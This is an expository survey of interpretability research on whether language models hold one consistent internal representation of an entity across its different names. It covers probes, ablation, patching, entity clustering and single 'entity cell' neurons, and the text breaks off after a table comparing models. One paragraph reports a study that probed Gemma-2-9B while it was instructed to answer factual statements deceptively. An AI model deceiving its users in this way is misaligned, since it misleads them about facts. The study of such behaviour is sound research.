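# Whether neural networks hold one consistent representation of a real entity

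## Entities, names and activations

The expressions "Obama", "the 44th president" and "奥巴马" (his surname in Chinese) can all refer to the same man. Someone who knows this can learn a fact about him under one name and use it under another. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It receives different input for each of the three expressions and computes new internal numbers each time one appears. Those numbers may amount to one representation of the man or to several that usually agree. If there is one, a correction made under one name should also apply under the others. If there are several, the model could give incompatible answers about him, and the conflict would not be visible in any single place inside it.

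### From text to activations

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, pointed out that databases of facts contain millions of entities, while the vocabularies of that time rarely exceeded 100,000 entries. For example, "France" had its own token but "United Kingdom" did not. Most people, places and companies therefore have no token of their own, and a model has to build its representation of them from several tokens.

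The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in one version of Meta's Llama 2), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their result to the vector already there. For the token at position *i* and layer *ℓ*:

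x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here *a* is the output of attention and *m* is the output of the feed-forward block. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes it as a workspace where information accumulates. The numbers in the vector at a given layer and position are the activations. In the usual design, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so words after "Obama" cannot affect the activations at that name.

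Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, define a neuron in a feed-forward block as a pair of vectors, a detector and an output vector. The block compares the detector with the residual stream to get a number, which is large when the stream contains the detector's pattern. It then multiplies the output vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. In Beckmann's idealised example, "Michael Jordan plays", attention carries the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where a detector responds to the two together and the output adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls".

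Neurons in real networks rarely correspond to a single property, and many respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attributes this partly to models packing more properties into their activations than they have neurons. A property then corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of activity across many neurons. Beckmann's account is compatible with this, because a layer's weights can link directions just as they can link neurons.

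The weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. Beckmann suggests that an association stored in the weights resembles a standing disposition that the right input triggers. Within one text, attention at a later mention of Obama can draw on the activations from an earlier one. Mentions in separate texts have only the weights in common.

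### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To test whether a model distinguishes Barack from Michelle Obama when a sentence gives only the surname, they would collect the activations at "Obama" from sentences about each person and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is present in an easily readable form. Fitting the same probe to randomly assigned labels is a useful check, because a flexible classifier can fit almost any labels. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or present in a form that a weighted sum misses. Even perfect accuracy doesn't show whether any later layer of the model uses the information the probe finds.

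To learn what the model uses, researchers have to change something and watch the output. Ablation suppresses a neuron or a direction. For a direction *w*, it subtracts from the activations *h* the part that lies along *w*:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If an ablation changes the model's answer, the model depended on what was removed or on something removed along with it, since ablations are seldom perfectly clean. An unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the model didn't depend on the removed part, because it may have used a second copy of the information.

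Patching copies activations from one run into another. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses pairs of prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the same sentence about Bill Gates. If copying the activations at Gates's name into the Merkel run switches the answer from "German" to "English", this shows that those activations are enough, in that setting, to determine which of the two answers the model gives. The result holds only for the layer and position chosen. Barez and colleagues also warn that an intervention can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

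Probes and patches start from a property that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for properties without such a list. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ, with most of the coefficients zᵢ at zero. Its training minimises

‖h − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. Each direction is a feature. Researchers label it by inspecting the texts on which it is most active, and can then ablate it or turn it up.

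The labels need some caution. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, so that "bank" becomes "investment bank" and "river bank". A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S can fail to activate on "short" because a feature for "short" activates instead. The number of features found for one city or person therefore depends partly on the dictionary.

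Information that a probe can decode from a model's activations may have little effect on the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a truth probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer factual statements deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Ablating 16 features that scored high on both rankings flipped the answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 such features flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. These probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but a much larger effect on the probe's output.

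The gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what affects its output also appears with facts about how things are classified. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that hierarchical relations were linearly readable in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions that carried them had only weak control over the model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, but patching those activations flipped the answer.

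### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of factual recall goes back to 2023, when Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The account has three steps:

1. Early feed-forward blocks add many attributes of the subject at the last token of its name, the only token of the name from which attention can see all the others.
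2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's activations.

Most of the evidence came from interventions. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced the probability by 35% to 45%. The researchers also mapped the activations at the end of the subject's name to vocabulary items. In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 items were words that Wikipedia passages associate with the subject, such as "NFL" and "quarterback" for the American footballer Joe Montana. The extraction step appeared in about 70% of predictions, so the account leaves out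 many facts.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls this account the canonical picture and lists refinements to it. One, from *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), is that several contributions add up to the answer, and that some attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) extract attributes of the subject regardless of which relation the prompt is about.

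Hochman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. They froze the activations at the subject's name at a given layer, so that all later layers received the same state there, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which fits the 2023 account. But when they searched for the smallest set of layers that was enough for a correct answer, it nearly always contained several layers, often with gaps between them. For about 80% of the facts, the search also found a different, deeper set that was enough. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model uses these deeper sets without intervention.

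They also tested whether a model first identifies the entity and then looks up the fact. They transplanted activations from each route into a new prompt and checked whether the model could write out the entity's full name from them. This worked somewhere along the main route in 12.9% of cases in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The test can miss an identity stored in another format, but the results give little support to the idea that recall has to pass through a stage where the entity's name can be read off.

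### One name for several entities, several names for one

Experiments on factual recall mostly give the model a full, unambiguous name, but ordinary text often doesn't. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two difficulties with names in ordinary text. Ambiguity means that one name can refer to several entities. "Obama" may mean Barack or Michelle, "Oxford" a city or its university, and "Georgia" a country or an American state. Variability means that one entity has several names, as with the rugby team known as both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

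Sakata and colleagues put a number on each. For ambiguity they use entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a name's occurrences that refer to entity *i*. A name that always means the same thing scores zero, and one that splits evenly between two entities scores log 2, about 0.69. For variability they count the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another, divide by the length of the longer name, and average over all pairs of names for the entity. Going from "Obama" to "Barack Obama" takes seven insertions for a name of twelve characters, or 0.58. "Obama" and "奥巴马" share no characters and score 1, the maximum. The measure concerns spelling only, so it cannot tell a translation from an unrelated nickname.

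To handle ambiguity, a model must produce different activations for the same tokens when they refer to different entities. It must also handle variability by producing similar activations for different names of the same entity. A rule based on spelling alone would fail at both tasks.

People who build databases face the same problem and solve it explicitly. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) surveys the large collections of facts, such as Wikidata, that search engines and other programs use. These collections are organised around individual entities and store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, sometimes with dates: Bob Dylan, married to, Sara Lownds, 1965 to 1977. To get one record per entity, software has to decide whether "Jordan" in a sentence means the basketball player or the country, and has to merge records that describe the same thing. Every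 name for an entity then leads to the same record, so a correction to that record applies whichever name is used. Constraints, such as a rule that each award category has exactly one winner a year, can also catch contradictions.

A language model has no such table. Its design doesn't reserve a place for Obama, ensure that "奥巴马" leads there, or check new associations against old ones. Training may still produce something that works like a record, since a shared representation would let the model learn each fact once instead of once per name. This is a reason to look for such a representation, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

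### Three senses of consistency

To say that a model represents an entity consistently can mean at least three things, and experiments usually test only one of them.

- **Geometric consistency**: activations for mentions of one entity lie close together and apart from those of other entities. Sakata and colleagues test this by asking how cleanly mentions fall into clusters.
- **Causal consistency**: the same internal component or state drives the model's answers about the entity in every context tested. Ablation and patching are the natural tests.
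- **Answer consistency**: the model's answers about the entity agree with one another however the question is put.

An early experiment by Heinzerling and Inui bears on the last of these. They trained models on statements such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" and then asked for the same fact in other words. The models could give the fact without more training when the new wording was very similar, but needed a further 5 to 100 training examples when it was less similar.

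Two names for the same entity can have similar activations and still lead a model to different answers. In an invented example, the chemist Ilse Varga is born in Graz and later publishes as Ilse Brandt. The model's activations consist of just three numbers: (5.0, 2.0, 0.3) at "Varga", (5.1, 2.0, −0.3) at "Brandt", and (−4.0, 1.0, 0.3) at the name of another chemist. Ilse's two names are about 0.6 apart and the other chemist's is about 9 away from both, so distance groups the names correctly. However, a later layer answers "Graz" when the third number is positive and "Linz" when it is negative. The model therefore gives the right birthplace for "Varga" and the wrong one for "Brandt", although both names refer to the same woman.

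A model could have two separate neurons, one that detects "Varga" and one that detects "Brandt", each with an output vector that adds "Graz". Its answers would agree under both names, but no shared component would produce them. Ablating the first neuron would remove the birthplace under "Varga" but not under "Brandt", and further training that altered only one of the neurons would make the answers disagree.

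In a third model, a single neuron activates for both names, but the training texts gave different birthplaces, and the neuron's output vector encodes both towns. A later attention head extracts "Graz" when the question uses "born" and "Linz" when it uses "birthplace". Ablating the neuron removes both answers, so the conflicting answers depend on the same component. None of the three definitions specifies what counts as a belief in a model, so they leave open whether this conflict is a contradictory belief.

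## Mentions of the same entity in five language models

Geometric consistency is the easiest sense of consistency to test on thousands of entities, because the test needs only activations and a record of which entity each mention refers to. Sakata and colleagues ran the test on five models: GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights (7B and 13B), Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Two years earlier, in *Geometric Locality of Entity Embeddings in Masked Language Models* (2023), Sakata, Yokoi and colleagues had looked for the same clusters in models that learn to fill in blanks.

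### How the experiment worked

The sentences came from a dataset that Milich and Akbik introduced in *ZELDA* (2023) for entity disambiguation, the task of matching each mention in a text to one entry in a knowledge base. According to *Evaluating Design Decisions for Dual Encoder-based Entity Disambiguation* (2025), the dataset's training set has 95,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with 2.6 million mentions of about 822,000 entities. Sakata and colleagues left out entities with fewer than five mentions and sentences longer than 500 tokens, and worked with 164,516 sentences about 7,877 entities. These entities are less than 1% of those in the training set, and the selection favours entities that Wikipedia mentions often.

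Sakata and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each name. When a name comes early in a sentence, the model cannot attend to the words after it. In "Georgia borders Florida", nothing before "Georgia" indicates the American state. They therefore used a method from *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024), giving the model every sentence twice in a row and taking the activations at the second occurrence of the name, where the model can attend to the whole first copy. The results describe what a model can work out about a mention from the full sentence. In ordinary text, which seldom repeats itself, the activations at an early mention may identify the entity less well.

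Sakata and colleagues compared the models with three baselines. One assigned a new random vector to every mention. Another assigned a single random vector to each name, so all mentions of "Obama" had the same vector. The third, FastText, is a set of pretrained word vectors. It also gives each name a fixed vector, but words with related meanings or similar spellings get similar vectors.

### Purity and inverse purity

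To score a model, Sakata and colleagues averaged the activations of all mentions of an entity, which gives the entity's centroid. They then assigned every mention to the nearest centroid. The mentions that really refer to entity *e* are class(*e*), and the mentions nearest to its centroid are cluster(*e*). With *N* mentions in total:

purity = (1/N) Σₑ maxₖ |cluster(e) ∩ class(k)|

inverse purity = (1/N) Σₑ |cluster(e) ∩ class(e)|

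F1 = 2 · purity · inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Suppose a text mentions the physicist Anna Keller seven times and the cyclist Jonas Keller three times, and each mention's activation is a single number. Four of Anna's mentions use her full name and have activations around 0. The other three use only "Keller" and have activations around 7.

| Person | Activations | Centroid | Nearest to Anna's centroid | Nearest to Jonas's centroid |
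|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −1, 0, 0, 1, 6, 7, 8 | 3 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Jonas | 1, 11, 12 | 8 | 1 | 11, 12 |

Anna's cluster contains four of her own mentions and one of Jonas's. Jonas's cluster contains two of his own and three of Anna's. Purity counts the largest group in each cluster, whoever it belongs to, so it is (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7. Inverse purity counts only mentions that are in their own entity's cluster, so it is (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6. F1 is about 0.65.

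Under this definition, inverse purity is the share of mentions that lie closest to their own entity's centroid. A perfect score is possible even when an entity's mentions form separate groups. If Jonas's three numbers were all 40 higher, his centroid would be 48, every mention would be nearest to the right centroid, and F1 would be 1. Anna's mentions would still form two groups, one for each way of writing her name.

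### Results for ambiguous and variable names

Sakata and colleagues sorted the names by difficulty, using the measures of ambiguity and variability introduced above. In their data "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, to the university 13 times, and 6 times each to a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency. Its entropy is

H = −(26/51 log 26/51 + 13/51 log 13/51 + 2 · 6/51 log 6/51) ≈ 1.20

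"Ohio" means the state 198 times and the river 12 times, and scores only 0.22. For an entity with the names "Emmy", "Emmys" and "Emmy Awards", each pair of names is scored by dividing the number of character edits between them by the length of the longer name. The three pairs score 1/5, 7/11 and 6/11, and the entity's variability is their average, 0.46.

They plotted F1 against each measure and took the area under the curve, which is roughly the average F1 over easy and hard names. The table gives the score at each model's best layer.

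| | Ambiguous names | Variable names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| New random vector for every mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| One random vector per name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |

Sakata and colleagues scored ambiguity for each name and variability for each entity, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Every model beat every baseline in both columns, although GPT-2's lead over FastText on variable names was small. All five models did markedly worse on entities with a variability above 0.8. For example, Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 on the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also goes by "Taugrés".

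The scores depend strongly on the layer. In Llama 2 7B, the score for ambiguous names was 0.38 at layer 0, before any attention, where the country Georgia and the state Georgia have the same vector. It rose to 0.81 after one layer and 0.87 at layer 8. For variable names, it rose from 0.29 to 0.82 at layer 7. Across the dataset, the five models scored highest at about a fifth of their depth, which agrees with the evidence from interventions that the subject's attributes accumulate early.

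After that peak, Llama 2 7B's score for variable names fell steadily to 0.64 at the last layer, close to FastText's level. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the score falls because predicting the next word interferes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) report a similar decline for ordinary words. Across 25 models, probes could easily identify the word being processed in early layers but had more trouble in deeper ones. Interference from next-word prediction can't be the full explanation, however, because the score for ambiguous names barely fell, dipping to 0.84 around the middle of the network and ending at 0.88. The later layers still separate the two Georgias, but their representations of different names for one entity become less similar.

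### From clusters to one representation

Vectors can score high on this measure without encoding any knowledge of entities. Over the whole dataset, random vectors scored an F1 of 0.01 in 20 dimensions but 0.99 in 4,096, which is higher than the 0.93 of Llama 2 7B's full activations. This happens because each mention helps determine the centroid it is compared to. If the random vectors have *d* independent coordinates with variance 1, and each entity has 20 mentions (about the average in this dataset), the expected squared distance from a mention to its own centroid is d(1 − 1/20), and to another entity's centroid d(1 + 1/20). In 20 dimensions these distances are 19 and 21, and chance variation of about 3 is larger than the difference. In 4,096 dimensions they are 3,891 and 4,301, and chance variation is only about 40, so nearly every random vector is closest to the right centroid.

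Sakata and colleagues noticed this and did their main analysis in 20 dimensions. To get there they used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which takes the entity labels as input and looks for directions *w* that maximise

(wᵀBw) / (wᵀWw)

where *B* measures how far apart the entities' centroids are and *W* how widely mentions scatter around their own centroid. LDA therefore selects the directions in which the clusters look best. A fair test would fit it on some mentions and score the others, but the paper describes no such split for LDA or for the centroids. It does describe one for a linear probe, which reached an F1 of about 0.9 on the 20-dimensional vectors. If LDA had already used the probe's test mentions, that test wasn't fully independent either. The random baseline offers no protection here, because Sakata and colleagues generated those vectors directly in 20 dimensions without LDA.

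Overfitting is unlikely to explain most of the score, since 20 directions leave little room to memorise accidental patterns for 7,877 entities. The experiment gives good evidence that a small part of the activation space groups mentions by entity. But even a result on held-out mentions wouldn't show that the complete activations for two names are close together, because LDA discards directions in which mentions of one entity differ, including any that separate its names. Later layers receive the complete activations, including the directions LDA discards.

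For ambiguous names, the layer 0 score of 0.38 makes the improvement look larger than it is. Using a fresh random vector for every mention scored 0.67, probably because only a few entities share each name and each mention is included in its own entity's centroid, which is often enough to match the two. GPT-2 scored 0.54 at layer 0, where its vectors depend only on the token and its position in the text. Some of the jump after the first layer may therefore occur just because the vectors now differ between sentences. The models' lead over the random vectors, about 0.2 for the four larger ones, is a better estimate of how much they contribute.

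The main worry with variable names is that the models may be relying on spelling. Over the whole dataset in 20 dimensions, FastText scored 0.85, the same as GPT-2 and not far below Llama 2 7B's 0.91, so most of that score is evidently available without reading the sentence. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Same Entity, Different Script*, where they trained a probe to detect whether two names belong to one person. On names in the Devanagari script, a classifier using five simple measures of string similarity matched the probe, at about 0.93. The probe did better than the classifier, scoring 0.91 against 0.80, only after they rebuilt the non-matching pairs so that the names looked more alike. The drop above a variability of 0.8 in Sakata and colleagues' experiment would be expected if the models also rely partly on shared spelling. However, names that vary this much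 may also be rarer, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

Sakata and colleagues point out two further limits that come from the data. If a model confuses Barack with Michelle Obama, the test can detect this only if both appear in the sentences. All the text was also in English, so the scores don't show whether "奥巴马" would be in the same cluster as "Obama".

### Rebuilding a name from its activations

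Clustering measures whether activations for different names become similar, whereas Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, studied how much of the name itself remains in the activations. They took the activations at the last token of a name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and fed them back into the same model in place of an ordinary input token, followed by a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the full name. They kept the model's weights fixed and used the same trained vector for all entities at a given layer.

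The models ranged from about 140 million to 7 billion weights, and the best reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. Microsoft's Phi-2 reproduced 64%, or 93% when it also received the original text and could copy the name from it. The control used new vectors trained to recover arbitrary three-token strings instead of names. Phi-2 then reproduced only 9% without the text and 19% with it. The activations at the end of a name therefore have something that those at the end of an arbitrary string lack. How often a name occurred in the training data mattered more than how many tokens it had.

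These results show that a model can combine several tokens into a unit, but they provide little evidence about whether it represents two names for an entity as the same unit. Morand and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the original wording, so they recorded a failure if the activations came from "NYC" and the model wrote "New York City". A model that represented New York identically under every name would score badly on this test, because the representation wouldn't indicate which name to write. The activations of successful models must therefore contain some information about the name. This is compatible with Sakata and colleagues' clusters only if that information lies mostly outside the directions that LDA selected.

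Another experiment by Morand and colleagues also suggests that an entity's name and the information about that entity are partly separate. Averaging the activations over all tokens of a name made the name easier to reproduce. But when the researchers trained a linear map from landmarks to their countries, the averaged activations worked less well than the last token's activations alone.

The Entity Lens applies the trained vectors to tokens outside names. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", Phi-2 produced "Paris" from the activations at the nickname and "Eiffel Tower" from those at "landmark". This example shows that a description can lead to the usual name, but not how often it does.

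### Whether the model uses what the names share

Nearby activations could come from one shared component, such as a neuron for Barack Obama, or from several that produce similar output, and later layers might not use the similarity. Sakata and colleagues tried two ways to connect their clusters to behaviour. First, they gave Llama 2 13B the question "Does X refer to A or B?", where A and B were similar entities such as San Diego and San Francisco, and patched the activations of a mention into the position of X. The model's answer was correct in about 74% of cases when the activations came from an early layer, compared with 50% by chance, so those activations can influence an answer about identity. Second, they compared how well each entity's cluster was separated with the model's accuracy on that entity. The correlation was only 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation.

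In the other test, Llama 2 7B completed sentences such as "[X] was founded in" for organisations under each of their names. The most common answer made up an average of 71% of the answers for 20 organisations whose own names look alike, compared with 39% for 20 whose names are very different. Sakata and colleagues read this as support for the idea that mixed-up representations cause inconsistent answers, but they selected the organisations by spelling, not by how well their activations clustered, and unfamiliar names could produce the same pattern.

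Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of names on a much larger scale. They asked models about 14,672 facts, referring to each subject by the title of its Wikipedia article and by alternative names that redirect to it. In all 13 models, some answers switched between right and wrong when only the name changed. Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. The models handled differences in punctuation or accents well and did worst with aliases and abbreviations, where the clusters were also weakest. Sometimes a model answered correctly when given the alternative name but not when given the article title.

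A model can also fail to connect two names when both are in the prompt. Gopal and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B in English whether two names, both in Latin script, belonged to the same person. It recognised only 56.3% of the matching pairs but rejected 99.6% of the non-matching ones.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) provides evidence that a language model can use the same representation for a concept's name and its description. The prompts never name the concept that the answer depends on. For example, one describes an object with gravity strong enough to trap light and leaves the model to complete the name of its boundary, "event horizon", which requires the model to identify the object as a black hole. Gong and colleagues derived a direction for each concept from a separate prompt that names it. They then removed that direction from the activations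 at the description and added the direction of a different concept. In five models with 8 to 70 billion weights, this brought the answer that fits the new concept into the top ten predictions in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random directions.

The result may not carry over to small models. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared descriptions with names for 200 everyday nouns in three models of up to about 4 billion weights. The activations after a description were more similar to those for the correct name than to those for control names. But copying the activations from a single middle-layer position only weakly affected whether the model produced the name.

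Nishida and colleagues also found a sign in the training data that models share facts across an entity's names. A model's accuracy under a given name rose with how often that name occurred, as one would expect if it learned facts separately for each name. But the entity's total frequency under all its names often predicted accuracy beyond that, which should not happen if the facts learned under each name were isolated. This is a correlation, and well-known entities may be easier for other reasons, but it is consistent with a model sharing some, but not all, of what it learns across names.

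## A neuron for Barack Obama, and entities swapped between questions

Interventions can show whether a single component makes the activations for different mentions of Obama similar, which clustering can't. If a single neuron gives a model access to what it has learned about Obama, suppressing that neuron should damage the model's answers to every question about him and leave its answers about other people intact. If the activations at his name form a reusable representation, copying them from one question into a question about someone else should make the model give the answer that is right for Obama.

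### Grandmother cells

Neuroscientists have argued since the late 1960s about whether the brain contains "grandmother cells", neurons that each stand for one person or thing. Alternatively, the brain may represent each person through a pattern across many neurons, most of which also help to represent others. The debate revived in 2005, when recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains revealed neurons that responded to one celebrity in many forms. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who made the recordings, argued in 2008 that even these were probably not grandmother cells. They could record from only a few neurons and show a limited number of pictures, so they were very unlikely to find a match if only one neuron responded to each person. Some neurons also responded to related people,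 including one that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

Yona and colleagues looked for an equivalent in language models, which they call an entity cell. An entity cell is a neuron in a feed-forward block whose detector responds to inputs about one entity and whose output vector leads the model towards facts about it. They tested seven models on 200 well-known people, places, organisations and works from PopQA, a set of questions with answers from Wikidata. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and more than half a million feed-forward neurons.

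### Searching for a candidate

The search uses prompts that keep the name and vary the relation, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". Yona and colleagues recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they subtracted each neuron's average over 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation over the same prompts. This gives a standardised activation *z*. They then ranked all neurons by a stability score:

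S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated across the prompts about one entity, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The table shows how to calculate the score for three invented neurons and two prompts.

| Neuron | z in prompt 1 | z in prompt 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
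| B | 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.03 | 0.03 | 137 |

Neuron A scores higher than B because it is nearly as active and much steadier, which the score is meant to reward. But C scores higher than both, although it is only about a fifth as active as A, because its two values are almost equal. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and among half a million neurons, some will have two nearly equal values by chance. They acknowledge that this can make the result for an individual entity unstable.

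The score also doesn't compare an entity with other entities, so a neuron that is active at every city name could get a high score for Paris. The ranking gives only a candidate, and it takes an intervention to show that the candidate matters for Paris in particular.

For 99% of the entities, the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the titles "Power" and "Saw". The ranking covers all 28 layers, so the method does not favour early ones. The result fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which early feed-forward blocks add a subject's attributes at the end of its name.

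### Suppressing the neuron and injecting it

Yona and colleagues suppressed each candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They scored the model's recall from the log-probabilities of correct answers, using names the model would not know as a baseline. The top neuron for Barack Obama is number 10941 in layer 2. When its factor reached −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The model could still continue the prompt fluently. Of the 200 top neurons, 131 passed automated checks that suppressing them substantially reduced recall about their own entity without causing a general breakdown.

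A factor of 0 would remove the neuron's contribution. A negative factor makes the neuron subtract what it would normally add, which could also cancel similar contributions from other neurons. The drop at −3 therefore shows that recall about Obama depends on the direction this neuron writes along, but it is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron itself.

The opposite test asks whether the neuron is enough to bring the facts back. It has three steps:

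1. Replace the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activations at X to their average over many entities.
2. Set the candidate neuron at X to the value it has for Obama, or to an amplified version of that value.
3. Check whether the first token of a correct answer is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

Yona and colleagues applied this test to the 131 entities that had passed the suppression check, with two questions for each. They counted only the 109 of 262 questions on which the unmodified model, given the real name, met the standard in step 3. Injecting the entity's own neuron restored 63.3% of these answers. Injecting another entity's neuron restored 1.8%, as did the average activations alone. Of 79 entities, 41 passed with the top neuron alone and 42 with a larger group, so one neuron was nearly always as good as several.

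The comparison with another entity's neuron shows that a strong disturbance at X isn't enough to produce the right answer. However, the 63.3% is probably too high. Yona and colleagues tried nine amplification factors between 1 and 200 and kept the best one for each entity, and some of these factors push the neuron far beyond its normal range. They name a test with one fixed factor as an important next step. Scoring only the first token is also lenient. If the correct answer is "United Kingdom", a model that is about to write "United States" gets credit for "United".

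Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to knowledge spread over the rest of the network. The Obama neuron acts on activations that already represent an average entity, and the later layers still have to produce "Michelle" when the question is about a spouse, so the neuron doesn't contain the facts the way a database record would.

### The entity or part of its name

To test whether a neuron responds to an entity or only to one spelling of its name, Yona and colleagues repeated the search with altered names for three entities. Most variant spellings and phrasings of Barack Obama's name led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a top neuron, as did the names for Paris in several languages. In these cases the neuron evidently responds to more than spelling.

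This test only identifies the top-ranked neuron under each name. A stricter test of causal consistency would suppress the neuron and check whether the model loses the same facts under every name. Three famous entities are also a small sample, given how often Nishida and colleagues found that a model's answers changed with the name.

The paper's list of 200 entities raises another doubt. It assigns one neuron to both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and one to both Troy and Helen of Troy. Japan and the Empire of Japan also share a neuron, which is less surprising because they are arguably the same country at different times. In all three pairs, the names end in the same word, and the search uses only the last token of the name. The Madrid neuron may therefore respond to the word "Madrid" in any spelling or language, and be active for any entity whose name ends with it.

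The last word can't be all that matters, though, because "Mexico" and "New Mexico" are listed with different neurons, in layers 1 and 4. The neuron that Troy and Helen share passed the suppression check for Troy but failed it for Helen, so the model's knowledge of Helen seems to depend mostly on something else. The neuron that Madrid and Atlético share passed for both, so facts about the club may depend in part on a representation of its city, much as the neuron for Jennifer Aniston also responded to her co-star.

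For most of the 200 entities, the two readings make the same prediction because a famous name usually has one dominant meaning, but an ambiguous name could distinguish them. "Georgia" is on the list with a single neuron, which Yona and colleagues found using prompts that don't indicate whether the country or the American state is meant. If that neuron tracks the word, it should be active at "Georgia" in sentences about both Tbilisi and Atlanta, whereas if it tracks the country, it should be active only in the sentence about Tbilisi.

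### Weaker results in other models

Further training of Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions hardly changed the results. The instruction-following version had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression check. But the two versions share most of their training, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. Models from other developers did much worse.

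| Model | Neurons that passed suppression, of 200 | Of these, entities that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

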